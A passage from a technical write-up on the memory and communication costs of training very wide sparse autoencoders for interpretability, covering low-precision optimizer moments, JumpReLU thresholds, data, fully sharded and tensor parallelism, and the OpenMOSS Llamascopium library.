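Reconstruction worsened much more on tokens with unusually long activation vectors. The main example is the first token of a sequence, whose vector is about 14 times the ordinary length at the chosen layer of Gemma and 55 times at the chosen layer of Qwen. The study left these tokens out of training and then measured how well each dictionary reconstructed them.

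On Gemma's first tokens, 8-bit moments raised the error to 23.46 times that of full precision, and stochastic rounding reduced it to 2.10 times. On Qwen's first tokens, the error without stochastic rounding was 5.59 times that of full precision, so longer vectors don't always bring a larger penalty. Still, the failure seems to require long vectors, because in an excluded class with shorter vectors than usual, every recipe's error stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times that of full precision.

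Precision in other parts of the training step mattered far less. Using 8-bit numbers only for the matrix multiplications hardly changed the error, and 16-bit moments raised it by a factor of 1.22. Each of these results comes from a single run. The recipe with 16-bit weights and 32-bit moments also kept 32-bit master weights, so its good result doesn't show that training works well without them.

The finding for 16-bit weights also conflicts with some practical experience. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a widely used dictionary library, warns that dictionaries often train poorly in bfloat16 for unknown reasons. Lost updates are one possible cause, and the few operations that chanind-goodfire kept in 32 bits may explain part of the difference. However, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 dictionaries in bfloat16 across three models,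 so the format is at least usable.

The rare-token error would matter to a researcher who reconstructs every position in a text, but not to one who always skips tokens with unusually large activation norms. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation norm exceeds 20 times the batch average at any layer, both in training and in evaluation. Nearly all of the discarded tokens are first tokens. The dictionaries in the Goodfire study were trained without these tokens, and including them might reduce the gap.

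The rare-token results may also not carry over to a million latents, because rare-token error changed with width. In twelve settings with 8-bit moments, it was 8 to 5,508 times the same dictionary's error on ordinary tokens, and this ratio generally rose with both width and training data. With full precision, the ratio also rose, from 2.77 at 32,768 latents to 17.34 at 131,072. The study included no full-precision dictionaries to compare with the twelve 8-bit settings, so the effect of 8-bit moments at the larger widths can't be isolated. chanind-goodfire expects the precision comparison to hold at greater widths because probing scores barely changed between 32,768 and 524,288 latents, but the probing benchmark is too noisy to settle this.

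Latents are active less often in a wider dictionary, which is another reason for caution. With 4,096 tokens per batch and k = 100, the average latent is active on 12.5 tokens in a dictionary of 32,768 but on only 0.39 in a dictionary of 2^20. Many latents in the wider dictionary would go through long runs of zero gradients, during which a coarsely rounded second moment may fail to shrink. The study has no quality results above 524,288 latents, and none for stochastic rounding above 32,768.

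### JumpReLU thresholds

Low precision caused a different failure in JumpReLU dictionaries by changing the number of active latents. With the same data and sparsity penalty, the average was 17.32 active latents per token in full precision, 69.76 with 8-bit moments, and 86.29 when chanind-goodfire added stochastic rounding. The target was 100, so the low-precision runs came closer to it by accident. The change did not show up in the training loss, and the difference in sparsity prevented a fair comparison of reconstruction quality.

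The problem came from storing the moments of the learned thresholds in 8 bits. The thresholds then moved by only 0.0783 times the learning rate per step, compared with 1.041 times with 32-bit moments. They rose too slowly, so too many latents stayed active.

Keeping 32-bit moments for the thresholds alone mostly solved this. In a shorter test, the corrected run had 27.13 active latents per token, compared with 19.59 in full precision and 331.28 with 8-bit moments throughout. For 2^20 latents, the change adds only about 6 MiB, because there is one threshold per latent. The evidence for the explanation comes from a single seed, but the precaution is worthwhile because it uses so little memory.

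### Other savings tried on dictionaries

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents with β1 = 0, as the Gemma Scope projects did, and likewise doesn't present the setting as a way to save memory.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces the number of learned values instead of their precision. Its smallest dictionaries have seven learned entries per decoder vector, or 293 times fewer learned values than a dense dictionary. The gradient and moments for those values would shrink by the same factor, but the pre-activations would not. Reconstruction is worse, in large part because of the trained encoder. Replacing the encoder with a slower search, which adds one latent at a time and refits the weights of those already chosen, closed most of the gap to dictionaries with larger decoders. The paper compares the sizes of finished dictionaries on disk, so the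 saving during training is less certain.

Low precision can also shrink the training data. Draye and colleagues stored a language model's activations as 8-bit integers and compressed them further, which reduced the files for one run from about 20 TB to 4 TB. The 8-bit conversion introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Storing activations this way saves disk space but doesn't change the optimizer's memory use.

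### The limits of one GPU

chanind-goodfire recommends 16-bit weights and 8-bit moments with stochastic rounding, plus 32-bit moments for any learned thresholds. At 2^20 latents on Gemma 2 2B, however, 16-bit moments look like the better choice. They take about 9 GiB more, which would still leave roughly 14 GiB free on an H100 with the language model loaded. The steps are no slower, and the rare-token error was lower, though only one run supports that last point.

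Eight-bit moments are useful when the dictionary would otherwise not fit. Extrapolation from the measured peaks suggests that an H100 that also holds Gemma 2 2B would run out of memory at about 1.3 million latents with 16-bit moments and 1.6 million with 8-bit ones. Larger language models lower these limits because their activation vectors are longer. At Gemma 3 27B's d of 5,376, memory for 2^20 latents would peak at about 82 GiB even with 8-bit moments, before loading any of the language model. The weights, gradients and 8-bit moments for the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 would take about 412 GiB even at Gemma 2 2B's much smaller d. That is more than three times the memory of an H200.

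## Data parallelism: copying the dictionary to every accelerator

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use several accelerators. It speeds up training, but every replica holds the whole dictionary, so it doesn't help when the dictionary is too large for one accelerator.

### One training step

Suppose eight replicas split a batch of 4,096 tokens, so each computes a gradient from 512 tokens. An all-reduce sums the eight gradients, and dividing by eight gives the average, which is the gradient that one accelerator would have computed from the whole batch. Every replica then applies the same Adam update to the same weights and moments, so the copies stay identical.

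BatchTopK is an exception, as with micro-batches, because each replica selects activations only from its own 512 tokens unless the replicas compare pre-activations.

Every replica needs its own weights, gradient and moments. For the dictionary of 2^20 latents on Gemma 2 2B, these take 72 GiB per accelerator in 32-bit precision, or 576 GiB over eight accelerators. Only the pre-activations shrink, from 16 to 2 GiB per replica, which lowers the minimum total per accelerator from 88 to 74 GiB. In theory that fits on an 80 GB H100, but code that holds eight of these 2 GiB arrays at once would again need 88 GiB. Adding replicas cannot reduce the total per accelerator below 72 GiB.

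### The cost of exchanging gradients

The gradient of this dictionary has 4.83 billion entries, or 19.3 GB at 4 bytes each. A common way to sum it is a ring all-reduce, in which each accelerator sends data only to its neighbor. The accelerators cut the gradient into D pieces and pass partial sums around the ring until each holds the finished sum of one piece. This half of the process is called a reduce-scatter. They then pass the finished pieces around the ring in an all-gather. Each half takes D − 1 rounds, so each accelerator sends

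2 × (D − 1)/D × 19.3 GB,

which is 33.8 GB for eight accelerators and approaches 38.7 GB for many.

The amount of data exchanged doesn't depend on the batch size, while the computation grows with every token. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model at 13.0 exaFLOP/s on 12,288 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, or about 1.06 × 10^15 operations per second on each. NVLink, the fast connection between neighboring GPUs, has a nominal speed of 900 GB/s in each direction on this hardware. At these speeds, a step on eight GPUs would take roughly the times below. The dense column assumes full matrix multiplications throughout. The sparse column counts only the encoder's forward pass, the one large dense operation left when the code skips inactive latents.

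| Batch | Tokens per GPU | Dense computation | Sparse computation | Gradient exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 512 | 14 ms | 2.3 ms | 38 ms |
| 131,072 | 16,384 | 449 ms | 75 ms | 38 ms |

With the smaller batch, the exchange takes nearly three times as long as dense computation and 16 times as long as sparse computation. Over a 100 GB/s network link, it would take 338 ms. These figures are idealized. True 32-bit multiplication would be slower than the rate assumed here, and actual dictionary code can be much slower. The Goodfire run at this width took about 0.8 seconds per step on one H100. Even a perfect eight-way split would leave 100 ms of computation per GPU, so the exchange would take up a smaller share of each step.

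Computation and the exchange both take time proportional to n × d, so the number of tokens per GPU at which they take equally long doesn't depend on n or d. In the example, it is about 1,400 for dense code and 8,200 for sparse code. Jayswal, in *Training at Scale*, gives a similar threshold of 2,550 tokens per chip for language models on Google's TPU v5p. A batch of 4,096 tokens is enough for only one such chip, while a batch of 131,072 is enough for 51.

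This helps explain why Gao and colleagues consider large batches very important for reducing the overhead of parallel training. They found that batch size hardly changed the final loss of dictionaries trained to convergence, as long as they adjusted the other settings. But it substantially affected the loss reached with a fixed amount of computation, which is a drawback of large batches. Large batches also take more memory, since 16,384 tokens need 64 GiB of pre-activations at this width. Gradient accumulation avoids the extra memory and still needs only one all-reduce per update.

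JAX's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* recommends plain data parallelism whenever a model fits on one chip with even a small batch. Narrow dictionaries easily meet this condition. Lieberum and colleagues relied on data parallelism for dictionaries with 16,384 latents, whose gradient takes only 0.3 GB for Gemma 2 2B. For wider dictionaries, they split the latents across accelerators instead, partly because data parallelism "causes a costly all-reduce of the full gradients."

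### Sharding what the replicas duplicate

The replicas don't all need to store the same moments. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, divides the duplicated arrays among them in three stages. In 32-bit training on eight accelerators, the example dictionary would need the following memory on each one:

| Arrays sharded | Weights | Gradient | Moments | Total kept | Sent per step |
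|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 GiB | 18 GiB | 36 GiB | 72 GiB | 33.8 GB |
| Moments | 18 GiB | 18 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 40.5 GiB | 33.8 GB |
| Moments and gradient | 18 GiB | 2.25 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 24.75 GiB | 33.8 GB |
| Moments, gradient and weights | 2.25 GiB | 2.25 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 9 GiB | 50.7 GB |

With the moments sharded, each accelerator updates one eighth of the parameters. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter gives each accelerator the summed gradient for its eighth. It updates those weights, and an all-gather sends the new values to the other accelerators. A ring all-reduce also consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, so sharding the moments doesn't increase the traffic.

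With the gradient sharded as well, each accelerator keeps only its own eighth of the summed gradient and frees the rest. But it must first compute a full gradient from its own tokens. If the code does this one matrix at a time, the encoder's gradient briefly takes another 9 GiB, for a peak of about 34 GiB.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) shards the weights too. *SimpleFSDP* (2024) describes how the accelerators gather a group of weights just before using it, discard it after the forward pass, and gather it again for the backward pass. They then average the gradients with a reduce-scatter, which leaves each accelerator with only its own shard. The two gathers and the reduce-scatter send 1.5 times as much data as an ordinary all-reduce. Fan and colleagues point out that the gathers repeat for every micro-batch unless the accelerators keep the full weights in memory, so gradient accumulation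 is also less useful here.

### OpenAI's objection to FSDP and pipelining

Gao and colleagues write that FSDP and pipeline parallelism are "inapplicable" to sparse autoencoders because these models have very few layers. They don't spell out the argument, but the arithmetic mostly supports the claim.

FSDP saves memory in a language model because each accelerator needs only a small part of the weights in full at any time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) models the peak as each accelerator's share of all the weight matrices plus one full matrix. With 100 equal matrices on eight accelerators, the peak is 13.5 matrices instead of 100. A dictionary has only two matrices, the encoder and the decoder, so its peak is 1.25 matrices instead of 2. In the example, the weights would take 11.25 GiB instead of 18 GiB, and adding accelerators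 could never bring them below the 9 GiB that one full matrix takes. For 16 million latents, the encoder alone would take 147 GB in 32-bit precision even at Gemma 2 2B's d, which is more than an H200's memory.

Even this requires the code to keep the encoder and decoder in separate groups, since gathering them together would again require the full 18 GiB. NVIDIA's documentation describes a similar precaution for a language model's input and output embedding tables, where separate FSDP groups limit the gradient buffer to the size of the larger table rather than both combined.

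The second difficulty is hiding the communication. A language model can gather the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer, but a dictionary has no earlier layer during which to gather the encoder. There is also too little work to cover the transfer. Fan and colleagues give a formula for the ratio of multiplication time to gathering time:

2sW / (b(1 − 1/r)F),

where s is the number of tokens per accelerator, W the link speed, b the bytes per weight, r the number of accelerators sharing the weights, and F the computing speed. With the GB300 figures above and 512 tokens per GPU, the ratio is 0.25, so gathering the encoder takes four times as long as multiplying by it. With 16,384 tokens per GPU the ratio rises to 8, and the gather could in principle be hidden if there were other work to do at the time. In practice, Gao and colleagues overlapped the encoder's data-parallel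 communication and the host-to-device transfers with other work, for "a small improvement."

FSDP could still work if the accelerators gathered the dictionary in blocks of latents instead of whole matrices. This is possible because each pre-activation depends on only one encoder vector. In the example, a block of 65,536 encoder vectors takes 0.56 GiB. This would solve the memory problem, but each step would still require sending 50.7 GB. Permanently splitting the latents across accelerators saves as much memory with far less traffic, so there is little reason to use FSDP this way.

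Pipeline parallelism puts different layels on different accelerators and passes micro-batches from one to the next. A dictionary could use at most two accelerators, one for the encoder and one for the decoder, which would halve the 72 GiB per accelerator. Little data would move between them, because the encoder would send only the selected values and their positions. But Fan and colleagues note that pipelines need roughly equal work at each stage. With n = 2^20 and k = 100, a sparse decoder does about one ten-thousandth of the encoder's work in the forward pass, so its accelerator would be idle for most of the step.

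The objection doesn't apply to sharding only the moments, which Gao and colleagues don't discuss. Adam updates each parameter separately, so the accelerators can divide two huge matrices as easily as a hundred small ones. On eight GPUs, this would save 31.5 GiB per GPU without adding traffic. Even with eight arrays of pre-activation size, the total would be about 57 GiB, so the million-latent dictionary would fit on H100s in 32-bit precision. An averaged copy of the weights could be sharded the same way.

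Dividing the update among the replicas would also make it faster. For each parameter, Adam reads the weight, gradient and two moments, then writes back the weight and moments. This amounts to 135 GB of memory traffic per update on every ordinary replica, or 17 GB per accelerator when the work is divided among eight. *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020) reports significant speedups from this kind of division on language and image models, without additional devices.

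*Canzona* (2026) describes how Megatron, NVIDIA's training library, packs all parameters into long buffers and gives each accelerator a continuous range to update. If a range ended in the middle of one of the dictionary's decoder vectors, no accelerator could rescale that vector to length 1 by itself. Cutting the buffers only between latents avoids this problem.

Sharding the moments is not enough for OpenAI's largest dictionary, though. With 16 million latents, the 32-bit weights would take up 295 GB even at Gemma 2 2B's d, and every replica would still have to store all of them.

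### Sending only the nonzero gradients

Most of the traffic in a small-batch all-reduce can be zeros. For TopK, let e_t be the reconstruction minus the input for token t, z_ti the value of latent i on that token, and w_i the latent's decoder vector. Apart from a constant factor, the reconstruction gradients for latent i are

decoder: Σ_t z_ti e_t

encoder: Σ_t (w_i · e_t) x_t,

where both sums include only the tokens on which the latent is active. Both sums are empty for a latent that is active on no token, hence the limit of B × k latents with a nonzero gradient.

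With 512 tokens and k = 100, a single replica can activate even fewer latents, at most 51,200 of the 2^20, or 4.9%. Their gradients take 0.94 GB instead of 19.3 GB. If the eight replicas gathered only these gradients, each would send at most 6.6 GB, about a fifth of the usual 33.8 GB. The replicas would still have to shrink the moments of the inactive latents, but that requires no communication.

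The replicas could send even less by exchanging the data needed to compute the gradients instead of the gradients themselves. The inputs, errors, selected values and positions for all 4,096 tokens take about 79 MB. Every replica already has the decoder vectors, so it could compute the full batch's gradient from this data. But all eight would repeat the same sparse gradient computation, and they would have to add the terms in the same order to keep their weights exactly equal.

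No published dictionary trainer appears to use either method. Gao and colleagues use sparsity to reduce computation and memory, but describe their data parallelism as standard. OpenMOSS's *Distributed Guidelines*, for a library that combines data and tensor parallelism, doesn't mention sparse gradient exchange. Zhuo and colleagues send only active latents, but they send them between accelerators that hold different parts of the dictionary, which doesn't change the gradient all-reduce.

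Sending only nonzero gradients would also save less with large batches. A replica processing 16,384 tokens could activate at most 1.6 million latents, more than the example dictionary has, although the actual number would be lower because common latents are active on many tokens. The extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents typically adds nonzero gradients for up to 512 dead latents per token. But large batches already involve more computation per all-reduce, so the saving would be greatest with small batches, where it is most needed.

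### Giving each GPU a different layer's autoencoder

The open-source TopK trainer documented in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* uses ordinary data parallelism by default. It copies every autoencoder to every GPU, which the guide calls "simple, but very memory inefficient." For projects that train many autoencoders at once, the distribute_modules option instead assigns the autoencoders for different layers to different GPUs.

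The guide's example trains an autoencoder on every second layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, so there are 16 autoencoders for eight GPUs. If each has 131,072 latents, like those EleutherAI released for this model, it would need 16 GiB for its parameters, gradient and moments with 32-bit Adam. Copying all 16 to every GPU would take 256 GiB per GPU, while placing two on each would take 32 GiB. EleutherAI reports that the example needs no more than 48 GB per GPU, including the language model in 8-bit precision. The autoencoders are independent, so their gradients need no all-reduce.

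This option can't help with one very wide dictionary, because it never splits an autoencoder across GPUs. The GPU that holds the million-latent dictionary would still need all 72 GiB, and the other seven would have nothing to train. The trainer wouldn't run with eight GPUs anyway, because it requires the number of GPUs to divide the number of layers evenly.

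## Tensor parallelism: splitting the latents across accelerators

Tensor parallelism splits a single dictionary across several accelerators, so it no longer has to fit in one accelerator's memory. Each of T accelerators holds the encoder and decoder vectors of n/T latents, along with their gradients and optimizer moments. The split works well because latents affect one another only through the sparsity rule and the sum that forms the reconstruction.

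With the dictionary of 2^20 latents on Gemma 2 2B split across eight accelerators, each would hold 131,072 latents. In 32-bit training with a batch of 4,096 tokens, each accelerator would need 9 GiB for weights, gradient and moments and 2 GiB for pre-activations, compared with 72 GiB and 16 GiB on a single accelerator. If the code keeps eight arrays of pre-activation size, the total would be about 25 GiB per accelerator. The memory per latent stays the same, so the maximum width grows in proportion to the number of accelerators. Training 16 million latents with the same d, batch size and eight arrays would take about 39 H100s.

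Draye and colleagues used this split to train a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. The transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, so at 16 bytes per parameter a full replica would need 304 GiB, while each GPU's eighth needs 38 GiB. Splitting the latents was also faster than data parallelism in their comparison.

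### The forward pass

Every accelerator starts with the same B tokens. For each token x, accelerator j computes

a_j = W_enc,j x + b_enc,j

z_j = σ(a_j)

p_j = W_dec,j z_j,

where the subscript j marks its slice of the latents. The partial reconstruction p_j has the full length d but includes only the contributions of that slice. The full reconstruction is

x̂ = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T + b_dec.

One all-reduce of B × d numbers computes this sum and gives every accelerator the result. The decoder bias must be added after the sum, or it would be counted T times.

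With JumpReLU, this is the only exchange in the forward pass. TopK and BatchTopK need another exchange before decoding to rank values from different slices.

For example, suppose there are two accelerators, a token x = (3, 2) and a decoder bias of zero. Each accelerator has one active latent with a value of 2. The first latent's decoder vector is (1, 0) and the second's is (0.6, 0.8), so the partial reconstructions are (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6). The all-reduce sums these, so both accelerators have x̂ = (3.2, 1.6).

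### The backward pass

Both accelerators also have x, so each can compute the error e = x̂ − x = (0.2, −0.4) without further communication. Because x̂ is the sum of the partial reconstructions, the gradient with respect to each of them equals the gradient with respect to x̂.

Each accelerator calculates its gradients without using the other's weights. With the constant factor left out, the gradient formulas in the previous section give the first accelerator a decoder gradient of 2 × (0.2, −0.4) = (0.4, −0.8) and an encoder gradient of 0.2 × (3, 2) = (0.6, 0.4). On the second accelerator, the dot product of the decoder vector with e is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the encoder gradient is (−0.6, −0.4).

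A language model split in the same way would need a second all-reduce at this point. Its earlier layers also have to learn, so each layer must pass back a gradient for its input. If δ_j is the gradient for the pre-activations on accelerator j, the part of the input gradient that comes through the encoder is

W_enc,1ᵀ δ_1 + W_enc,2ᵀ δ_2 + … + W_enc,Tᵀ δ_T.

To compute the gradient with respect to x, the accelerators would have to exchange another B × d numbers, because each can compute only its own term of the sum. In ordinary dictionary training, x comes from a frozen language model and nothing before the encoder is trained, so the training code can skip both this exchange and the matrix multiplications that produce the terms.

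Some training methods do need the input gradient. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders in all layers of a small model at once, with a loss that included the difference between the original model's predictions and those of the model with the transcoders in place. The gradient then has to pass through the later transcoders to reach the earlier ones, so splitting the latents across accelerators in such a run would require the second all-reduce.

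### Local steps and small exchanges

Each accelerator can do most of the remaining work without communicating with the others. Adam treats every parameter separately, so each accelerator can update its own slice. Each decoder vector lies entirely on one accelerator, which can rescale the vector to length 1 and remove the part of its gradient parallel to it. Each JumpReLU threshold is stored on the same accelerator as its latent. Every accelerator processes the whole batch, so it can also record how long each of its latents has been inactive.

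A few steps need totals over all the latents. The table gives the sizes of these totals for the example dictionary in 32-bit precision and excludes the selection of the top k.

| Step | Numbers summed over accelerators | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Main reconstruction | B × d | 36 MiB |
| Second reconstruction, from dead latents | B × d | 36 MiB |
| Penalty with a target number of active latents | up to B | 16 KiB |
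| Decoder bias, if also subtracted from the input | d | 9 KiB |
| Gradient norm for clipping | 1 | 4 bytes |
| Total number of dead latents | 1 | 4 bytes |

The only large addition is the second reconstruction, which doubles the main traffic. It is needed for the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents.

Accelerators must exchange their counts of active latents when the strength of the sparsity penalty depends on how far the total is from a target, as in the Gemma 3 dictionaries. A simple penalty on each active latent can be computed locally.

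The decoder bias gradient usually needs no communication between accelerators either. Every accelerator has the same reconstruction errors, so each can compute the same gradient and update its own copy of the bias. But some autoencoders also subtract this bias from x before encoding. This adds a second gradient through the encoder, and the accelerators have to sum their contributions to it.

To compute the gradient norm, each accelerator sums the squares of its own gradient entries. The accelerators then add these sums together and take the square root. The code has to count the decoder bias only once, because every accelerator holds a copy of it.

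### The 2n/B ratio

In data parallelism, the accelerators sum a gradient of about 2nd numbers. In tensor parallelism, they sum a reconstruction of Bd numbers. For the same global batch, number of accelerators and precision, the ratio is

2nd / Bd = 2n / B.

With n = 2^20 latents and a batch size of B = 4,096, tensor parallelism communicates 512 times less data than data parallelism. In a ring all-reduce over eight accelerators, each accelerator would send 66 MB instead of 33.8 GB. At NVLink's nominal 900 GB/s, the transfer would take 0.07 ms instead of 38 ms.

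The activation width d cancels out, so the ratio is the same for small and large language models. Larger batches reduce it. With the 131,072-token batches that Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the ratio would be 16 at 2^20 latents and about 244 at 16 million. Tensor parallelism would lose its advantage when the batch size B reached 2n, or about 2.1 million tokens at 2^20 latents.

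Gradient accumulation doesn't change the ratio if B is the number of tokens per update. Data-parallel replicas exchange the accumulated gradient once per update, while tensor-parallel accelerators exchange a smaller reconstruction for every micro-batch.

For a cross-layer transcoder with L layers and n latents in each, the ratio becomes n(L + 3) / (2B), because the accelerators must sum a reconstruction for every layer. Zhuo and colleagues used 36 layers, 32,768 latents per layer and 32,768 tokens per update, which gives 19.5. Tensor parallelism still sends far less data, but the remaining traffic is substantial. On 128 GPUs, their version with both encoder and decoder split by latent took 1.025 seconds to process 8,192 tokens, including 0.224 seconds of communication, mostly for the all-reduce of the reconstructions.

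### Costs of splitting the latents

Under tensor parallelism, every accelerator needs every token in the batch. In the example, one batch of 32-bit activations takes 37.7 MB, so copying it from main memory to all eight accelerators would move 302 MB, whereas data-parallel replicas need only 37.7 MB in total. To avoid the extra copying, each accelerator can load an eighth of the batch and share it with the others in an all-gather. Each would then send another 33 MB, which lowers tensor parallelism's traffic advantage over data parallelism from a factor of 512 to 341.

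Host-to-device transfer time matters most for narrow dictionaries, where the computation is short. Lieberum and colleagues found that these transfers could take longer than the update itself, so they used data parallelism for 16,384 latents, even though the traffic ratio of 8 at their batch size favored tensor parallelism. For wider dictionaries, they recommend only as much data parallelism as the transfers require.

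The inputs, reconstructions and errors also take up memory on every accelerator, whatever T is. They need only 0.11 GiB in the example, but would need 3.4 GiB with 131,072 tokens.

The other cost is that each matrix multiplication gets smaller as T grows, while the all-reduce doesn't. Let F be an accelerator's computing speed and W the link speed in bytes per second. With 4-byte numbers, the time for the all-reduce divided by the time for the encoder's forward multiplication is

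4(T − 1)F / (nW).

Neither B nor d appears here, so a larger batch doesn't change the ratio. With the GB300 figures from the previous section, the ratio is 0.03 for eight accelerators. The all-reduce would take as long as the multiplication at about 223 accelerators over NVLink, or 26 over a 100 GB/s network. These limits are idealized because they ignore the fixed delay of starting each operation. At T = 512, each accelerator would have 2,048 latents and 0.036 ms of encoder multiplication, so fixed delays could easily take longer than the arithmetic.

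The accelerators also can't start the backward pass until the all-reduce finishes, and a dictionary has no other layer for them to compute in the meantime. Lindsey and colleagues warn that slow links between machines can severely slow training once a cross-layer transcoder needs more than one eight-GPU machine.

At moderate T, however, the smaller multiplications can be more efficient than those in data parallelism. A tensor-parallel accelerator applies each encoder weight it reads from memory to all 4,096 tokens, whereas a data-parallel replica reads eight times as many weights and applies each to only 512. Lieberum and colleagues likewise recommend larger batches per chip for wide dictionaries, because the chip then spends less time moving data between its main and fast memory. They processed a batch for a dictionary of 131,072 latents in 45 ms on eight TPUv3 chips, at 50.8% of their peak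 speed.

Lindsey and colleagues benchmarked sharding on four NVIDIA A40 GPUs, with 524,288 latents and a batch of 65,536 tokens. Splitting by latent reached 40% of the theoretical speed, while splitting the decoder along d instead reached 47.8%, so the latent split isn't always the fastest choice, even within one machine.

### Combining both methods in a grid

A training run can arrange D × T accelerators in a grid. Each row holds one complete dictionary, split into T slices, and processes its own part of the batch. Each column holds D copies of the same slice.

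OpenMOSS, the interpretability group behind the open-source library Llamascopium, illustrates combined data and tensor parallelism with eight GPUs in two rows of four. GPUs 0 to 3 process the first half of the batch and GPUs 4 to 7 process the second. The two GPUs in each column, such as GPU 0 and GPU 4, hold the same quarter of the latents. The GPUs in each row sum their partial reconstructions, while those in each column average the gradients for the slice they share. Each column also has to combine its records of latent activity, because a latent that is inactive in one half of the batch may be active in the other.

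For the example dictionary, eight accelerators could use any of four grids. The traffic figures are the amounts that each accelerator sends per step.

| D × T | Weights, gradient and moments | Pre-activations | Reconstruction traffic | Gradient traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 9 GiB | 2 GiB | 66 MB | 0 |
| 2 × 4 | 18 GiB | 2 GiB | 28 MB | 4.8 GB |
| 4 × 2 | 36 GiB | 2 GiB | 9 MB | 14.5 GB |
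| 8 × 1 | 72 GiB | 2 GiB | 0 | 33.8 GB |

Pre-activation memory is the same in every grid, because each accelerator always handles an eighth of the token-latent pairs. The 1 × 8 grid sends the most reconstruction data, but it needs the least parameter-related memory and has the lowest total traffic. Adding a second row doubles the parameter-related memory and multiplies total traffic by about 74. With more rows, each accelerator needs fewer tokens, so extra rows make sense mainly when loading tokens is the bottleneck.

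Language-model training usually keeps tensor parallelism inside a machine, where links are fast, and runs data parallelism between machines. For a wide dictionary with a small batch, splitting the latents across machines can be better. With two machines of eight GPUs each, a 2 × 8 grid (two data-parallel copies, each split over eight GPUs) would send 2.4 GB of gradients per GPU between the machines, which would take 24 ms at 100 GB/s. A 1 × 16 grid (one copy split over all sixteen GPUs) would send 71 MB of reconstructions, which would take 0.7 ms even if all of it went over the slower link. The difference is smaller for cross-layer transcoders, because their reconstructions cover many layers.

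### Different layouts for the language model and the dictionary

The language model that supplies the activations doesn't have to use the same kind of parallelism as the dictionary. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries, each with about 32,000 or 131,000 latents, on Llama 3.1 8B. They describe a method that uses data parallelism for the language model and tensor parallelism for the dictionary, on the same GPUs.

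Each GPU holds a complete copy of the language model and a buffer of its activations. At each dictionary training step, every GPU draws a small batch from its own buffer. An all-gather combines these into one larger batch, and each GPU processes the whole batch with its own slice of the dictionary. Once training has used half of the buffered activations, it pauses while the language models refill the buffers.

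Producing activations and training the dictionary use different kinds of parallelism because they have different bottlenecks. Producing activations is slow but needs less memory, so it benefits from independent copies of the model working on different text. A dictionary training step is fast, but the dictionary's weights and gradients take up a lot of memory, so splitting them across accelerators is more useful.

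He et al. say that the method reduces the memory bottleneck but give no measured savings. The savings can be estimated for their wider dictionaries, which have 131,072 latents and d = 4,096. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer moments take 16 GiB, or 2 GiB per GPU when split across eight GPUs. The 14 GiB saved on each GPU is almost enough to hold a 16-bit copy of the language model, which takes about 15 GiB. The all-gather adds little traffic by comparison, since one token's activations take 8 KiB in 16-bit precision.

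EleutherAI's library for cross-layer transcoders gathers activations from different GPUs in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest improving this by passing batches around a ring of GPUs. Each GPU would encode one batch while sending it to the next GPU, so no GPU would have to store all the batches at once, and much of the transfer could overlap with computation. Lindsey and colleagues knew of no public implementation.

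### Where automatic sharding falls short

The software that He and colleagues released with their dictionaries, Language-Model-SAEs, is now called Llamascopium, according to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. It relies on two PyTorch features. A DeviceMesh describes the grid of accelerators and names its dimensions, here "data" and "model". A DTensor, or distributed tensor, acts like one large array in the program, although each accelerator stores only its own piece.

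The programmer specifies which dimension of each array to split along which dimension of the grid. The source code in OpenMOSS's *Models* splits the encoder matrix, decoder matrix and encoder bias by latent along "model", and copies the decoder bias to every accelerator. None of these is split along "data", so every row of the grid has the same weights. The same code works with a single row.

OpenMOSS can't always rely on PyTorch to work out the necessary communication from these instructions. Some PyTorch operations don't handle DTensors correctly, and others run slowly or use unnecessary memory, so OpenMOSS sometimes has to convert DTensors back to ordinary local arrays and handle the operations manually.

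The library calculates decoder norms without communication between accelerators, because each decoder vector is stored whole on one accelerator. Each accelerator computes the norms of its own vectors as ordinary arrays, then labels the results as pieces of one DTensor.

One of the sparsity penalties uses each latent's average activity over the batch. OpenMOSS computes part of this average locally to reduce memory use in the backward pass. A comment in the code attributes the extra memory use to a likely DTensor bug. The output is correct either way, so testing only the output wouldn't reveal the extra memory use.

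The library also gathers more data than it needs when it counts dead latents. It assembles, on every accelerator, the full list of flags marking which latents are dead and then sums them, though summing one local count per accelerator would give the same total. This inefficiency is harmless because the list takes only about 1 MiB at 2^20 latents, assuming one byte per flag.

Saving the dictionary can be a more serious problem. Each process loads only its own slice from a file in the common safetensors format, but to save in that format, every process first assembles the full weights, even though only one writes them to disk. For the example dictionary, the full weights take 18 GiB on each accelerator, twice what each needs for its share of the weights, gradient and moments when they are split across eight accelerators. For 16 million latents at the same d, the full weights would take 295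 GB on each accelerator, more than twice the capacity of an H200. The library also supports a distributed checkpoint format that can save the slices separately, but according to a comment in the code, saving in this format currently fails during sweeps, which train several dictionaries with different settings.

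## Finding the top k latents when they are spread over many accelerators

Under tensor parallelism, a token's k largest latents may be on any of the T shards. Each accelerator can rank its own n/T pre-activations, but it can't compare them with those on other shards without communication.

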